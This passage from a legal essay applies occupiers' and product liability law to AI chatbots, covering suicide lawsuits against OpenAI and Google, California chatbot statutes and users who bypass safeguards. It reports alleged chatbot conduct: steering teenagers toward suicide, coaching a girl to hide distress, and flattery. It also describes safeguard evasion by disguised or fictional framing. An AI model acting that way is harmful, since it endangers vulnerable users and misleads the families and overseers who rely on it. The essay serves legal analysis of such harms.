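A private suit filed in San Francisco on the same day does raise that issue. It concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh, Lebanon, who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. According to Tech Justice Law, which represents his family with the Social Media Victims Law Center, he had no history of mental health problems, and a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, his father, Charbel Habib, says that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions alone.

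In June, four months before the family sued, OpenAI said in a statement quoted in PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, "We believe kids should be treated like kids." It said it had therefore built age prediction, released tools for parents and banned advertising aimed at children.

Mathias was old enough to use ChatGPT under its terms, which require a parent's permission for users under 18. If he had that permission, he was closer to an invitee than a trespasser, and his family wouldn't need § 339. Reasonable care towards invitees already takes account of some invitees being young. Judge Conway likewise let *Garcia* proceed without classifying 14-year-old Sewell Setzer. A pupil whose school supplies the chatbot also has permission to use it. The special rule for trespassing children matters most for those under 13, who are also the most likely to meet its condition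 that the child didn't see the danger.

The family may find foreseeability harder to prove than duty. A company can train a chatbot to respond when a user mentions suicide, but the family says these conversations began with philosophy. A safeguard triggered only by explicit warning signs could miss the early stages. The family's lawyers could answer that a company offering long, intimate conversations to 15-year-olds ought to test where those conversations lead.

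### Does an age estimate make a child known?

Many companies now estimate users' ages from signals such as the subjects they raise and when they are online. This could bring a child within the stronger protection that land law gives to trespassers the occupier knows about, although an estimate gives only a probability that the user is a child.

Suppose that a service has a million users, of whom 50,000 are children. Its software correctly flags 90% of the children and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It flags 45,000 children and 47,500 adults, so a flagged user is slightly more likely to be an adult. The company can hardly be said to know that any particular flagged user is a child, but it has good reason to suspect it, which would be enough on Justice Reavley's reading of "reason to know". Precautions that barely inconvenience an adult, such as a reminder to take a break, would be reasonable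 for everyone flagged. The software also misses 5,000 children. The company can't identify them but can predict that they are there, and § 339 requires no more than that on this point.

If a company owed a duty only to users it knew were children, it would benefit from not estimating ages, much as the Houston building's owner benefited from never inspecting its staircase. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025, addresses this problem. It requires an app's developer to request a signal that places the user in one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. According to a California Assembly analysis, a developer who receives the signal is deemed to have actual knowledge of the user's age range. This applies even if the developer deliberately ignores the signal, according to LexBlog, although "clear and convincing" internal information can override the signal.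 The signal depends on the age someone entered when setting up the device, so a child can still appear to be an adult if that age was false.

### California's duty to a known minor

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, regulates "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that it may be unclear whether the definition covers more general chatbots.

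Some of the duties protect every user. An operator must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It owes three further duties to a user it "knows is a minor":

- to disclose that the user is talking to an AI;
- to remind the user by default, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
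- to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

The law firm ZwillGen notes that the statute doesn't explain when an operator "knows" a user's age. A child who successfully lies about her age may never trigger these duties, although the suicide protocol still protects her.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The statute leaves other legal duties in place, so a family can also bring a negligence claim.

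On 10 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", which will replace California's three duties to known minors. CalMatters reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, and that OpenAI supported it. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. These include default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day, and reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm or emotional reliance. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct route to a crisis line.

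This moves the law closer to § 339, because the operator has to plan for children it cannot identify. However, new California statutes normally take effect on 1 January, which would end the old duties to known minors before the new safeguards begin on 1 July 2027.

A child who suffers actual harm from a breach of the main safeguards will be able to sue, as will a parent on the child's behalf. The $1,000 minimum award will not apply, and a claim for emotional harm will require serious emotional distress. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to ensure that a companion chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of the listed harms to minors (CalMatters, 2026). Legislators removed that general duty before passing the bill. A child harmed in a way that the specific safeguards don't cover will have to rely on other law, including negligence.

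## Businesses that build on a model, and their users

Many people use an AI model without dealing with the company that trained it. Suppose a pharmacy's website has a new chatbot that runs on a developer's model. A customer asks how much of a medicine to take, gets a dangerous answer and follows it. The pharmacy has a contract with the developer, but the customer deals only with the pharmacy and may never have heard of the developer.

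The pharmacy is like a shopkeeper and its customer is like an invitee, so the pharmacy owes the customer reasonable care. The developer's duty is less clear, because the land categories depend on a person's dealings with the occupier. The law on suppliers of goods once had a similar rule, under which a supplier's duty depended on who had signed the contract, but courts abandoned it.

### From the mail coach to the motor car

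In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), Wright had contracted with the Postmaster-General to supply a mail coach and keep it in repair. Others had a separate contract to provide horses and drivers, and they hired Winterbottom. The coach gave way because of hidden defects while he was driving it, and the fall lamed him for life. The Court of Exchequer held that he could not sue Wright, who had promised only the Postmaster-General that the coach would be safe.

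The judges saw no other place to limit liability. If the driver could sue, Lord Abinger reasoned, so could every passenger, and anyone on the road whom the coach injured when it overturned. Winterbottom's side argued that he needed a claim against Wright because nobody could sue the Postmaster-General. Lord Abinger replied that Winterbottom might be "remediless altogether".

New York's highest court took a different view in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916). Buick had sold a car to a dealer, who sold it to Donald MacPherson. MacPherson was thrown out when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that Buick owed him a duty of care although he had bought nothing from Buick. In his view it was enough, whatever the contracts said, that a carelessly made car was reasonably certain to endanger life and that Buick knew people other than the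 dealer would use it without testing it again. Buick's argument would have protected only the dealer, who was almost certain not to use the car.

Cardozo drew partly on land law. He cited *Indermaur v. Dames*, the 1866 English case that established the occupier's duty to business visitors, for the principle that anyone who invites others to use an appliance must take reasonable care. He wrote that a manufacturer that sells a car to a dealer "invites the dealer's customers to use it". On this reasoning, a downstream user is almost the manufacturer's own invitee.

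The House of Lords reached a similar result in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a case brought by a woman who said she had found a snail in a bottle of ginger beer that her friend had bought. Lord Macmillan cited *MacPherson* as a sign of how far American law had advanced. Lord Atkin pointed out that the court in *Winterbottom* had ruled on the written pleadings, without hearing evidence about the coach.

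These decisions are the strongest precedent against varying an AI company's duty according to its relationship with the injured person. The law once set suppliers' duties this way, but courts abandoned the approach for physical injuries. The endless lawsuits that Lord Abinger feared did not follow, partly because claimants still had to prove carelessness and causation.

### The wheel that Buick bought

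Buick had bought the defective wheel from the Imperial Wheel Company. The dissenting judge noted that Imperial was reputable and had supplied Buick with 80,000 wheels, none of which had previously been found to have bad wood. Buick had relied on Imperial to test them. Cardozo held that this was no excuse, because Buick was responsible for the finished car and had to put the parts through "ordinary and simple tests". There was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have found the defect.

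In the pharmacy example, the pharmacy is in Buick's position and the developer in Imperial's. The pharmacy knows that its customers will act on the chatbot's answers without checking them, so it can't defend itself merely by saying it chose a leading developer's model. An ordinary and simple test might be to ask the chatbot several hundred common questions about doses and have a pharmacist mark the answers.

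Such a test would be less reliable for a model than for a wheel, because a model can answer a question correctly a hundred times and then get it wrong. The developer of a hosted model can also change it after the pharmacy has finished testing. The pharmacy would therefore need to repeat its tests and know when the model had changed.

*MacPherson* settles less about the developer's duty, because Cardozo expressly left open whether the maker of a component owed a duty to the final user. He thought the component maker's carelessness might be too remote a cause of harm, since it would usually endanger the user only if the manufacturer of the finished product had also failed to inspect the component.

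### When a supplier can leave safety to its customer

Later rules dealt with component makers more directly. Under Section 5 of the Third Restatement's volume on product liability, the supplier of a component is liable if the component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participates in integrating the component into the finished product, the integration makes that product defective, and this defect causes the harm. A supplier of a sound component is not liable just because its customer used it badly. The commentary adds that giving technical advice alone is not substantial participation.

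If the model mixes up adults' and children's doses no matter who uses it, the component is defective and the developer is responsible. The pharmacy is at fault if the model works well but the pharmacy has given it an out-of-date table of doses. The developer would share responsibility for the resulting error if its engineers had helped the pharmacy design the service and decided that nobody needed to check the table.

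It is harder to say whether a general-purpose model is defective if it is accurate enough to draft letters but not to recommend doses. The developer would argue that the pharmacy chose the wrong tool. That argument would be convincing if the developer had told customers not to use the model for medical advice, but weak if it had advertised the model to pharmacies.

Under section 388 of the Second Restatement, a supplier who knows or has reason to know that a product is likely to be dangerous must take reasonable care to warn the people it expects to use it, unless it has reason to believe that they will realise the danger themselves. The supplier may sometimes warn its immediate customer and rely on that customer to pass the warning on. Whether this is reasonable depends on how serious the danger is, how reliable the customer is, and how difficult it would be to reach the users directly.

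In *Webb v. Special Electric Co.* (2016), the California Supreme Court held that a customer's expertise does not by itself excuse a supplier from warning users. Special Electric had supplied asbestos to Johns-Manville, a manufacturer that knew a great deal about the material. Special Electric also had to show that it had actually and reasonably relied on Johns-Manville to warn the people who would handle the asbestos, and it had not shown this.

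If a developer finds that its model encourages delusions in very long conversations, it might reasonably explain the problem clearly to a hospital that uses the model and leave the hospital to manage the risk. It would have less reason to rely on a two-person start-up selling a companionship app. A developer that hosts the model can also change how it responds to users without the deployer's help. Warning the deployer would not excuse the developer for failing to fix a defect it could reasonably have fixed.

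Both sections deal with goods, and courts have not settled whether an AI service counts as a product. Ramakrishnan lists private access to a model and open-source release among the arrangements that strain the limits of product liability. But a court could ask the same questions in an ordinary negligence case. MacKenzie (2025), a retired judge, takes this approach in *AI Tort Liability*. He argues that developers, deployers and users can each bear a share of the fault, and that courts already know how to divide it. A deployer might be careless in choosing an unsuitable system, failing to train its staff, or relying on the output for important decisions when it knows the system is inaccurate. The American Law Institute has also taken up the division of fault in its project on AI.

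Dividing fault this way gives each company a reason to blame the other. Choi warns that AI companies may outsource work or reuse other people's code partly to shift liability. A user who sees only a chat window can't tell whether the model, the deployer's instructions or the deployer's data caused a bad answer, and may have to sue both companies to find out.

### The landlord who hands over the keys

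Land law has its own version of the problem. A landlord who lets a building is usually no longer its occupier, and the tenant owes visitors the occupier's duties. Under §§ 355 and 356 of the Second Restatement, the landlord is generally not liable to the tenant or the tenant's guests for dangerous conditions, whether they existed when the tenant moved in or arose later. The sections that follow make exceptions where the landlord:

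- has promised to keep the premises in repair (§ 357);
- knew or had reason to know of a hidden danger and did not tell the tenant (§ 358);
- let the premises for a purpose that involves admitting the public (§ 359);
- kept control of a part of the building that the tenant uses or that affects the tenant's safety, such as a shared staircase (§§ 360 and 361);
- carried out repairs carelessly (§ 362).

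The exceptions suggest different duties for different ways of supplying a model. A developer that lets a deployer send requests to a **hosted model** is like a landlord who keeps control of a shared staircase. Every tenant's visitors use the staircase and only the landlord can mend it, so the landlord must take reasonable care to keep it safe for them. The deployer is like a tenant who controls their own front door. It decides who may use the service, tells the model how to behave and knows what the service is for. The developer may know much less about the service, so a request for the lethal dose of a drug may look the same to it whether it comes from a toxicologist's reference tool or a homework app for teenagers.

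Responsibility for a **customised model** depends largely on who customises it. A developer whose own staff adapt a model for a bank and weaken its safeguards resembles a landlord who repairs the stairs badly. If the bank retrains the model itself, the developer may argue that it could not foresee the result. That argument is weaker if the retraining happens on the developer's computers, because the developer can then test whether the safeguards still work before it lets the bank use the new version.

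A developer that **publishes a model's weights** loses control of the copies and so comes closest to the ordinary landlord. It would still have to disclose hidden dangers it knew about. The exception for public premises in § 359 would require more. Under that rule, a landlord must take reasonable care to discover and remedy dangers that exist at the handover if it has reason to expect that the tenant will admit the public before making the place safe. Cardozo used the rule as an analogy in *MacPherson*, contrasting a tumbledown house, whose landlord is not liable to the tenant's guests, with a building let for immediate use as a place of public entertainment.

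A developer that publishes a model's weights and expects companies to put them straight into public products is like the second landlord, and should test the model before release. Sharing the weights with a few research laboratories would be closer to letting the house. Anyone who then adapts the published model and offers it to others, even an unpaid hobbyist, takes on duties too.

### Air Canada's chatbot

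In the best-known ruling on a deployer's responsibility, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia small-claims tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Jake Moffatt had booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022 after a grandmother died. The chatbot on the airline's website suggested that passengers could apply for a bereavement fare after booking, but employees later said that the airline didn't allow this, according to extracts from the decision in barnoldlaw (2024), a legal blog. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 plus interest and fees, according to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*.

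Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for the information its website gave customers. Apparently nobody offered evidence about who designed the chatbot, and the tribunal didn't need it to decide the claim.

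The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its result is what one would expect from *MacPherson*. A company that offers its customers a chatbot can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software or its supplier. If a supplier caused the error, the airline could try to recover the money under their contract.

However, Moffatt's loss was financial, and the duty arose because Moffatt was the airline's customer. Someone who read the same answer and then booked with another airline would have had a much weaker claim. Courts no longer limit duties by relationship when carelessness causes physical injury, but they often still do when it causes only financial loss. An outside developer would probably have owed Moffatt nothing for the lost discount.

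### Job applicants and Workday

Derek Mobley is suing Workday, which supplies software that employers use to screen job applicants. He alleges that the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Mobley says he has applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that use it and been rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour. The employers chose and paid for the software, while Mobley encountered it only because he applied for jobs.

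In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley's federal discrimination claims proceed, rejecting Workday's argument that the statutes did not cover a software vendor. The statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be an agent if employers had delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting or advancing candidates. She saw no reason to treat screening by software differently from screening by a person.

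Judge Lin tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical case. A vendor knows that its software rejects everyone who attended a historically black college, but the employers who use the software don't know this. The employers have not discriminated intentionally, so if the vendor is not liable either, it seems nobody is. Judge Lin interpreted the statutes to close this gap, whereas Lord Abinger had accepted a similar one when he said that Winterbottom might have no remedy.

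Her ruling would not settle a negligence claim, because it depends on the statutes' definition of an employer. It also assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, including that the software takes part in decisions rather than just applying each employer's criteria. Negligence law would be a poor substitute for the statutes, because it generally does not cover purely financial losses, and a lost job opportunity is usually one. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend developers' duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries, where a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. This might cover a model that rejects applicants because of their race.

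The case has grown but has not reached trial. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people with age discrimination claims to join as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In 2026 a judge refused to dismiss claims under California law, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age discrimination group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

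Workday now describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the applicants challenge. It says that each employer switches on and configures the disputed features, and that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If that comparison is sound, it casts doubt on whether the software caused the rejections. It does not show that a vendor should owe applicants nothing when its software does reject them unlawfully. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

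### A pupil, her school and Google

A lawsuit filed on 2 November 2026 raises the same question about physical safety. The parents of a 13-year-old North Carolina girl, whom the complaint calls Emma Doe, are suing Google over its Gemini model. The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) describes it as the first known case accusing Google of negligence over AI on Chromebooks, the laptops that many schools issue. Emma is a user of Google's product, but the customer is her school.

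According to *Emma v. Google* (2026), an account by Emma's lawyers at EdTech Law Center, Google's AI appeared one day in response to an ordinary search on her school laptop, though she had not gone looking for a chatbot. In December 2025 she began using AI Mode, the search engine's Gemini-powered chat feature, heavily, and by March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. The complaint alleges that Gemini convinced her that she had severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, and coached her to hide her distress from her family.

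On 17 March the school's monitoring software flagged a document that Emma had titled "Funeral", according to Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026). Her lawyers say the alert went to a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier, and that the counsellor warned her parents. Her mother, who was away from home, logged into the school account and watched Emma write a suicide note before Emma's father reached her. The complaint alleges that Google's own products never sent an alert, and its claims include negligence, defective design and failure to warn. The case has moved to a federal court, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

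Under *Winterbottom*, Emma would have no claim, because Google's arrangement was with her school. *MacPherson* makes that argument difficult for Google, because a company that supplies software for pupils' laptops knows that pupils will use it, just as Buick knew that the dealer's customers would drive its cars.

Google could still argue that the school was better placed to protect her. The school chose the laptops, knew her age and ran the monitoring software. The argument would be stronger if the school knew about AI Mode and could have switched it off. But Google can rely on the school as an informed intermediary only if the school was in fact informed. Emma's lawyers allege that Google gives ordinary account holders full records of their conversations with its AI but withholds them for student accounts, so schools and parents cannot see what a child is discussing. They also cite tests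 by KORA, a research initiative, in which the Gemini model released that December failed dozens of measures of how it handled young people's mental health. If that is right, the component itself may have had a defect that no school could have fixed.

A jury might still assign part of the fault to the school, particularly for sending alerts to someone who no longer worked there. That could leave Emma with less compensation, because American public schools often have some immunity from negligence claims. Relieving Google of any duty would be worse for her, because she would be in much the same position as Winterbottom, with a supplier that owed her nothing and a public body she might not be able to sue.

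### A lesser status or a question of precautions?

New Hampshire's supreme court faced a similar choice about landlords in *Sargent v. Ross* (1973). A four-year-old girl had fallen to her death from a steep outside staircase at a house where her babysitter was a tenant. The court dropped the landlord's general immunity and required landlords to take reasonable care. Courts would still consider whether the landlord had kept control, whether the defect was hidden and whether the public used the place, but only as evidence of how foreseeable and unreasonable the risk was.

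The same approach suits people who use a model through another company's product. A developer should owe them reasonable care to prevent physical injury, and the deployer's role should affect what that care requires. In the pharmacy example, the developer can reasonably leave a pharmacist to check the table of doses, because the pharmacist is better able to do it, but it can't reasonably leave the pharmacy to correct a fault in the model that only the developer can find. If the deployer is a start-up that can't test the model, the developer may even have to do more for the start-up's users than for its own subscribers, whose conversations it can monitor and whose safeguards it sets itself.

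## Users who bypass safeguards

Someone who bypasses a chatbot's safeguards and is harmed by following its answer looks more like a trespasser than any other adult user does. They usually have permission to use the service, but not in that way.

### Visitors who exceed their permission

A lawful visitor can become a trespasser without leaving the premises. Lord Justice Scrutton gave the best-known English illustration in *The Calgarth*, a 1927 shipping case, when he said that someone who asks you in to use the staircase isn't asking you to slide down the banisters. In 1936 the House of Lords treated dockworkers who were lawfully aboard a barge as trespassers because they had stood on a hatch cover to unload cargo, knowing they ought not to use it.

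In May 1995, John Tomlinson, aged 18, went with friends to a country park in Cheshire. Large signs prohibited swimming in the lake, but the Law Gazette reports that people swam anyway and that there had been accidents over the years. Tomlinson dived into shallow water, hit the bottom and broke his neck, which paralysed him. He was allowed to be in the park but not to swim there, so he sued under the 1984 Act, which covers trespassers.

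The Court of Appeal ruled for Tomlinson by two to one. According to Litigation Letter's *Liability to trespasser*, it held that signs were not enough when the council knew they didn't work, and that the council breached its duty by not following advisers' recommendation to plant over the lake's sandy beaches. Estates Gazette's *Lords rule on duty owed to trespassers* adds that the court held the two councils that managed the lake one-third responsible. The House of Lords reversed the decision in *Tomlinson v Congleton Borough Council* (2003), and he received nothing.

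In *Extracts from the House of Lords Judgement*, Lord Hoffmann reasons that the lake was no more dangerous than any other open water in England, so the risk came from what Tomlinson chose to do there. Adults may take obvious risks, and an occupier rarely has to stop them and doesn't have to do more just because people ignore the signs. The judges also thought it unjust to destroy beaches that families enjoyed harmlessly just to protect a reckless few. Tomlinson's status hardly mattered to this reasoning, since Lord Hoffmann thought the council would not have had to do more even for a lawful visitor.

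Scrutton's example later happened in a Newcastle pub. Ruth Geary tried to slide down the banister of a staircase, fell almost four metres onto a marble floor and was left unable to use her arms or legs. The pub knew that customers did this and that some had hurt themselves. After a later accident it wound rope around the banisters, which stopped the sliding and cost less than £300. Her claim still failed in the High Court in *Geary v JD Wetherspoon Plc* (2011), because she accepted that she had known the risk and known that sliding wasn't allowed.

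These cases would help an AI company if the user knew as much about the danger as Geary did, but often he won't. A person who gets past a refusal to discuss a drug knows that the drug is dangerous, but he may not know that the dose in the chatbot's answer is ten times too high.

The lake was also passive, unlike a hosted chatbot. Lord Hoffmann noted that no power boats or jet skis threatened "unlawful swimmers" at the park. If a council boat had run Tomlinson over, the signs would have been a much weaker defence.

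There are exceptions even for obvious dangers. Lord Hoffmann made one for people who make no genuine and informed choice, such as children who don't recognise a danger and prisoners whose despair leads them to harm themselves. Another covers a defendant who has taken responsibility for the claimant's safety. The High Court of Justice cited a case in which a gym had taught a man to somersault without making him aware of the dangers, then left the crash mats where he could practise alone. The gym was liable because of its teaching; access to the mats alone would not have made it liable. A chatbot that coaches a user through a forbidden activity step by step is more like that gym than the lake.

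### When millions of people break the terms

Terms of service contain many rules, and breaking one can't be enough to make a user a trespasser for every purpose. Tomlinson broke his neck swimming in a lake where signs forbade it. A chatbot user who shares an account against the rules and then receives a dangerous answer about medicine is more like a visitor who parked badly and fell through a rotten jetty, because the rule he broke had nothing to do with the danger.

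Some rules do concern the danger, such as the ban in ChatGPT's terms on using it for suicide or self-harm. But many users come close to breaking that rule. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Raine v. OpenAI*, Wired reported in November 2025 that 1.2 million people a week, or 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, expressed suicidal thoughts or plans to it. Not all of them were asking for help to harm themselves, and the company is unlikely to want people to hide such thoughts. It would be strange if the terms reduced the care owed to the users whom self-harm safeguards exist to protect.

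A company that knows about a forbidden use and leaves the accounts open may not be consenting to it. Land law distinguishes consenting to something from tolerating it. Dale Glenn, one of the two Missouri farmers whose cable injured Eric Humphrey, testified that he didn't mind people riding four-wheelers on the farm and only wanted to keep trucks out. Humphrey still conceded that he was a trespasser. A user whose forbidden use was tolerated may likewise be unable to show that the company gave permission, but he can use its knowledge in another way.

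### OpenAI's defence in *Raine*

Adam Raine, the 16-year-old Californian after whom Adam's Law is named, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. In November OpenAI replied that his death resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted by Futurism.

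According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says the teenager broke its rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm and bypassing its safety measures. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

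The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and told Claims Journal (2025) that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The family also accuses the company of releasing the GPT-4o model despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring picked up more than 200 mentions of suicide. It also alleges that the company had technology that blocked users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

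OpenAI's defence depends most on its claim that the misuse was unforeseeable. In California, misuse of a product generally defeats a claim entirely only if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, though foreseeable misuse can reduce the damages. OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen users bypassing its safeguards, because its own terms forbid it.

Both sides could use the 100 referrals. They are evidence that OpenAI took precautions, which a jury might find adequate. But they also suggest that its software had repeatedly detected the danger to Adam in particular. If so, calling him a trespasser would not defeat the claim, because § 336 protects known trespassers. The jury would still have to decide what OpenAI should have done as the referrals accumulated.

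No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence. *Raine* is now one of the coordinated *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which the families were still litigating when KQED covered them on 1 December.

### Frequent intruders and Humphrey's case

A company usually knows that people get past its safeguards, even if it doesn't know about a particular user. The closest rule in land law is § 335, on constant trespassers, which Missouri adopted in *Humphrey v. Glenn*.

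The Supreme Court of Missouri ordered a new trial but found enough evidence for a jury to hold the Glenns liable. Most of that evidence came from the family's own testimony. They had put up the cable because of "constant problems" with trespassers, and it had occurred to Dale Glenn that somebody might ride into it at neck height. Yet when the family was busy in the fields, a month could go by without anyone checking that the warning signs were still there.

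The Glenns' precautions showed that they expected intruders. The same is true of an AI company that builds safeguards, repairs them when users find a way past, and has terms that forbid bypassing them. So the company can't rely on the reason the Missouri judges gave for the usual trespasser rule, which is that intruders are unforeseeable.

Other conditions would still limit the company's liability. One is that people must intrude constantly. If 1.2 million users are 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly total, the total is about 800 million, and a bypass that only one user in 100,000 manages would still occur about 8,000 times a week. A court would have to decide whether "constantly" refers to the number of intrusions or the proportion of visitors who intrude. The evidence must also concern the place where the person was hurt. Humphrey needed evidence about the south entrance, where he was hurt, so a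 user hurt by advice about drugs would need evidence that people often got past the safeguards on drugs.

The danger must also be one that trespassers are unlikely to discover, which explains why Humphrey's case is consistent with *Tomlinson*. In both cases the occupiers knew that people ignored the signs, but Humphrey couldn't see the cable, whereas Tomlinson knew the lake well.

If Humphrey's rule applies, the occupier need only take reasonable care to warn. A chatbot can easily do that in the conversation itself. A refusal that explains the danger may be enough warning for a user who continues, but "I can't help with that" doesn't explain the reason for the refusal or how unreliable the next answer may be. If a court treated the chatbot as an activity, § 334 would apply to constant trespassers instead of § 335, and would require reasonable care in carrying on any activity that could kill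 or seriously injure them. That may mean more than a warning. But not every state accepts these exceptions, and the Missouri judges noted that Michigan had never adopted § 335.

### What even a burglar is owed

For ten years, intruders broke into an empty Iowa farmhouse that belonged to Bertha Briney. In June 1967 she and her husband Edward tied a shotgun to a bed and wired it to fire when anyone opened the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to leg height at Bertha's suggestion. A month later Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door and lost part of his lower leg.

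In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the jury's award of $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. It gave no opinion on whether punitive damages were proper in such a case, because the Brineys had not objected to them at trial. An owner may not use a device to inflict harm that he would have no right to inflict in person, and the court quoted the first Restatement's view that a warning notice would not change this. Katko's burglary did not reduce his award, since a victim's carelessness is traditionally no defence to intentional harm. Justice Larson dissented, partly because he thought the jury should have decided whether the Brineys had meant to shoot anyone or only to scare them. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it a crime to set a trap that could seriously injure someone.

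English law also protects burglars, though less generously. William Newbery, aged 76, slept in his allotment shed in Derbyshire to guard his belongings. At two in the morning on 12 March 1988, he woke to the noise of Mark Revill and another man trying to break in. He put a shotgun through a small hole in the door and fired without being able to see, wounding Revill in the arm and chest. The trial judge valued the injuries at £12,100, as The Independent reported, but reduced the award to £4,033 because he found Revill two-thirds to blame.

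In *Revill v Newbery* (1995), Newbery argued that a criminal injured while committing his crime should get nothing. All three Court of Appeal judges rejected that argument. Lord Justice Evans said that it would make a trespassing criminal "effectively an outlaw", with no right to compensation for any injury. Lord Justice Neill added that it did not matter that Newbery was the occupier, because a friend staying in the shed would have owed Revill a similar duty if he had fired the gun. This supports judging an AI company's own conduct under ordinary negligence rules, whatever the user's status.

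### An AI equivalent of a trap

An AI company would be setting a trap equivalent to a spring gun if it programmed its system to recognise people seeking forbidden instructions and give them a version altered to injure anyone who followed it. Announcing this in the terms of service would be no defence. Refusing to answer, closing the account or reporting a threat to the police is more like locking a door. A useless decoy answer would also be acceptable, provided nobody could get hurt by relying on it.

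The comparison is more literal for machines that can move. The column *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* uses *Katko* to examine whether an owner may let a security robot seriously injure or kill a thief to protect property. An owner who could not lawfully do that in person should not be allowed to do it with a robot.

Traps also hurt the wrong people. The Supreme Court of Iowa cited a case in which a spring gun killed a policeman who had opened the unlocked door of a shoe repair shop. Software that looks for misuse makes similar mistakes. Suppose a company secretly sends users it suspects of misuse to a less accurate model, and its software wrongly flags a nurse with an urgent question about an overdose. She gets a worse answer and has no way of knowing it. Secretly switching models resembles the Glenns' unmarked cable, a precaution against intruders that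 became a hidden danger. It differs from a spring gun because nobody meant to hurt her.

### Reducing damages for the claimant's fault

A court that allows a claim by someone who bypassed safeguards can still make him bear part of the loss. Under the old English rule, a claimant's carelessness could defeat his whole claim. England replaced that rule with apportionment in 1945, and most American states now reduce damages too. Missouri and California reduce them by the claimant's percentage of fault, however high it is. In Texas, a claimant who is more than 50% at fault recovers nothing. Revill, who was two-thirds at fault, would have recovered a third of his damages in California and nothing in Texas.

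*Tomlinson* moved English law away from dividing fault between the parties when an adult chooses an obvious risk. The High Court of Justice described two other cases in which trial judges had divided it. One judge took 50% off the damages of a man who dived into the shallow end of a hotel pool, and the other took 75% off those of a man who fell at an indoor climbing centre. In both cases, the Court of Appeal held that the defendant had no duty to protect the claimant from the risk and dismissed the claim. Michigan moved in the opposite direction in the icy forecourt case, where the obviousness of the danger became relevant to breach and shared fault.

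A court apportioning fault would probably assign an AI company a larger share than Newbery bore. The judge in his case compared a burglary planned at leisure with the reaction of a frightened old man who had just woken up. A company chooses its safeguards over months, with test results available, so it cannot claim the same allowance for a sudden, frightened reaction.

### Five users

Suppose five people bypass the safeguards or restrictions of a hosted service and are physically injured. The company knew that users often did this, and it could have reduced each danger at a reasonable cost.

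- A 16-year-old wants to see whether he can get forbidden instructions for a chemistry experiment. A reaction that the chatbot called harmless burns him.
- A security researcher tests a household robot that runs on the company's model, without permission. The robot's arm fails to stop and breaks her wrist.
- A suicidal man presents a request for dangerous information as fiction, then uses the answer to injure himself.
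- A fraudster who has bypassed the safeguards many times builds a device to steal bank card details. The instructions are wrong and he gets a severe electric shock.
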